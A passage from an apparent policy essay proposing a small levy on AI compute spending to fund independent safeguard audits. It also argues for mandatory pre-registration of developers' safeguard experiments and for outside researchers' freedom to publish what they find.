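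The money required is small by the industry's standards. A levy of 0.1% on what Anthropic alone spent on computing power and related infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 would raise about $10 million, enough for several moderate-assurance audits. If a public body distributed the money, developers could not reward researchers for favourable findings. Qualified people are scarcer than money, so some of it should pay for training.

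Companies would still control most of the data. They know how people use their models, which safeguards failed and what staff knew before a release. Only they can test a safeguard on a random share of their customers. If they choose which results to publish, the evidence will make their safeguards look better than they are, just as New York's published audits probably made hiring software look fairer than it was.

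A law could require large developers to register such experiments before they begin and report every result, including failures. Outside researchers could then check the analysis inside each developer's systems, so that customers' conversations stay there. The researchers' contracts should let them publish whatever they find, as in Australia's study of its social media age limit.
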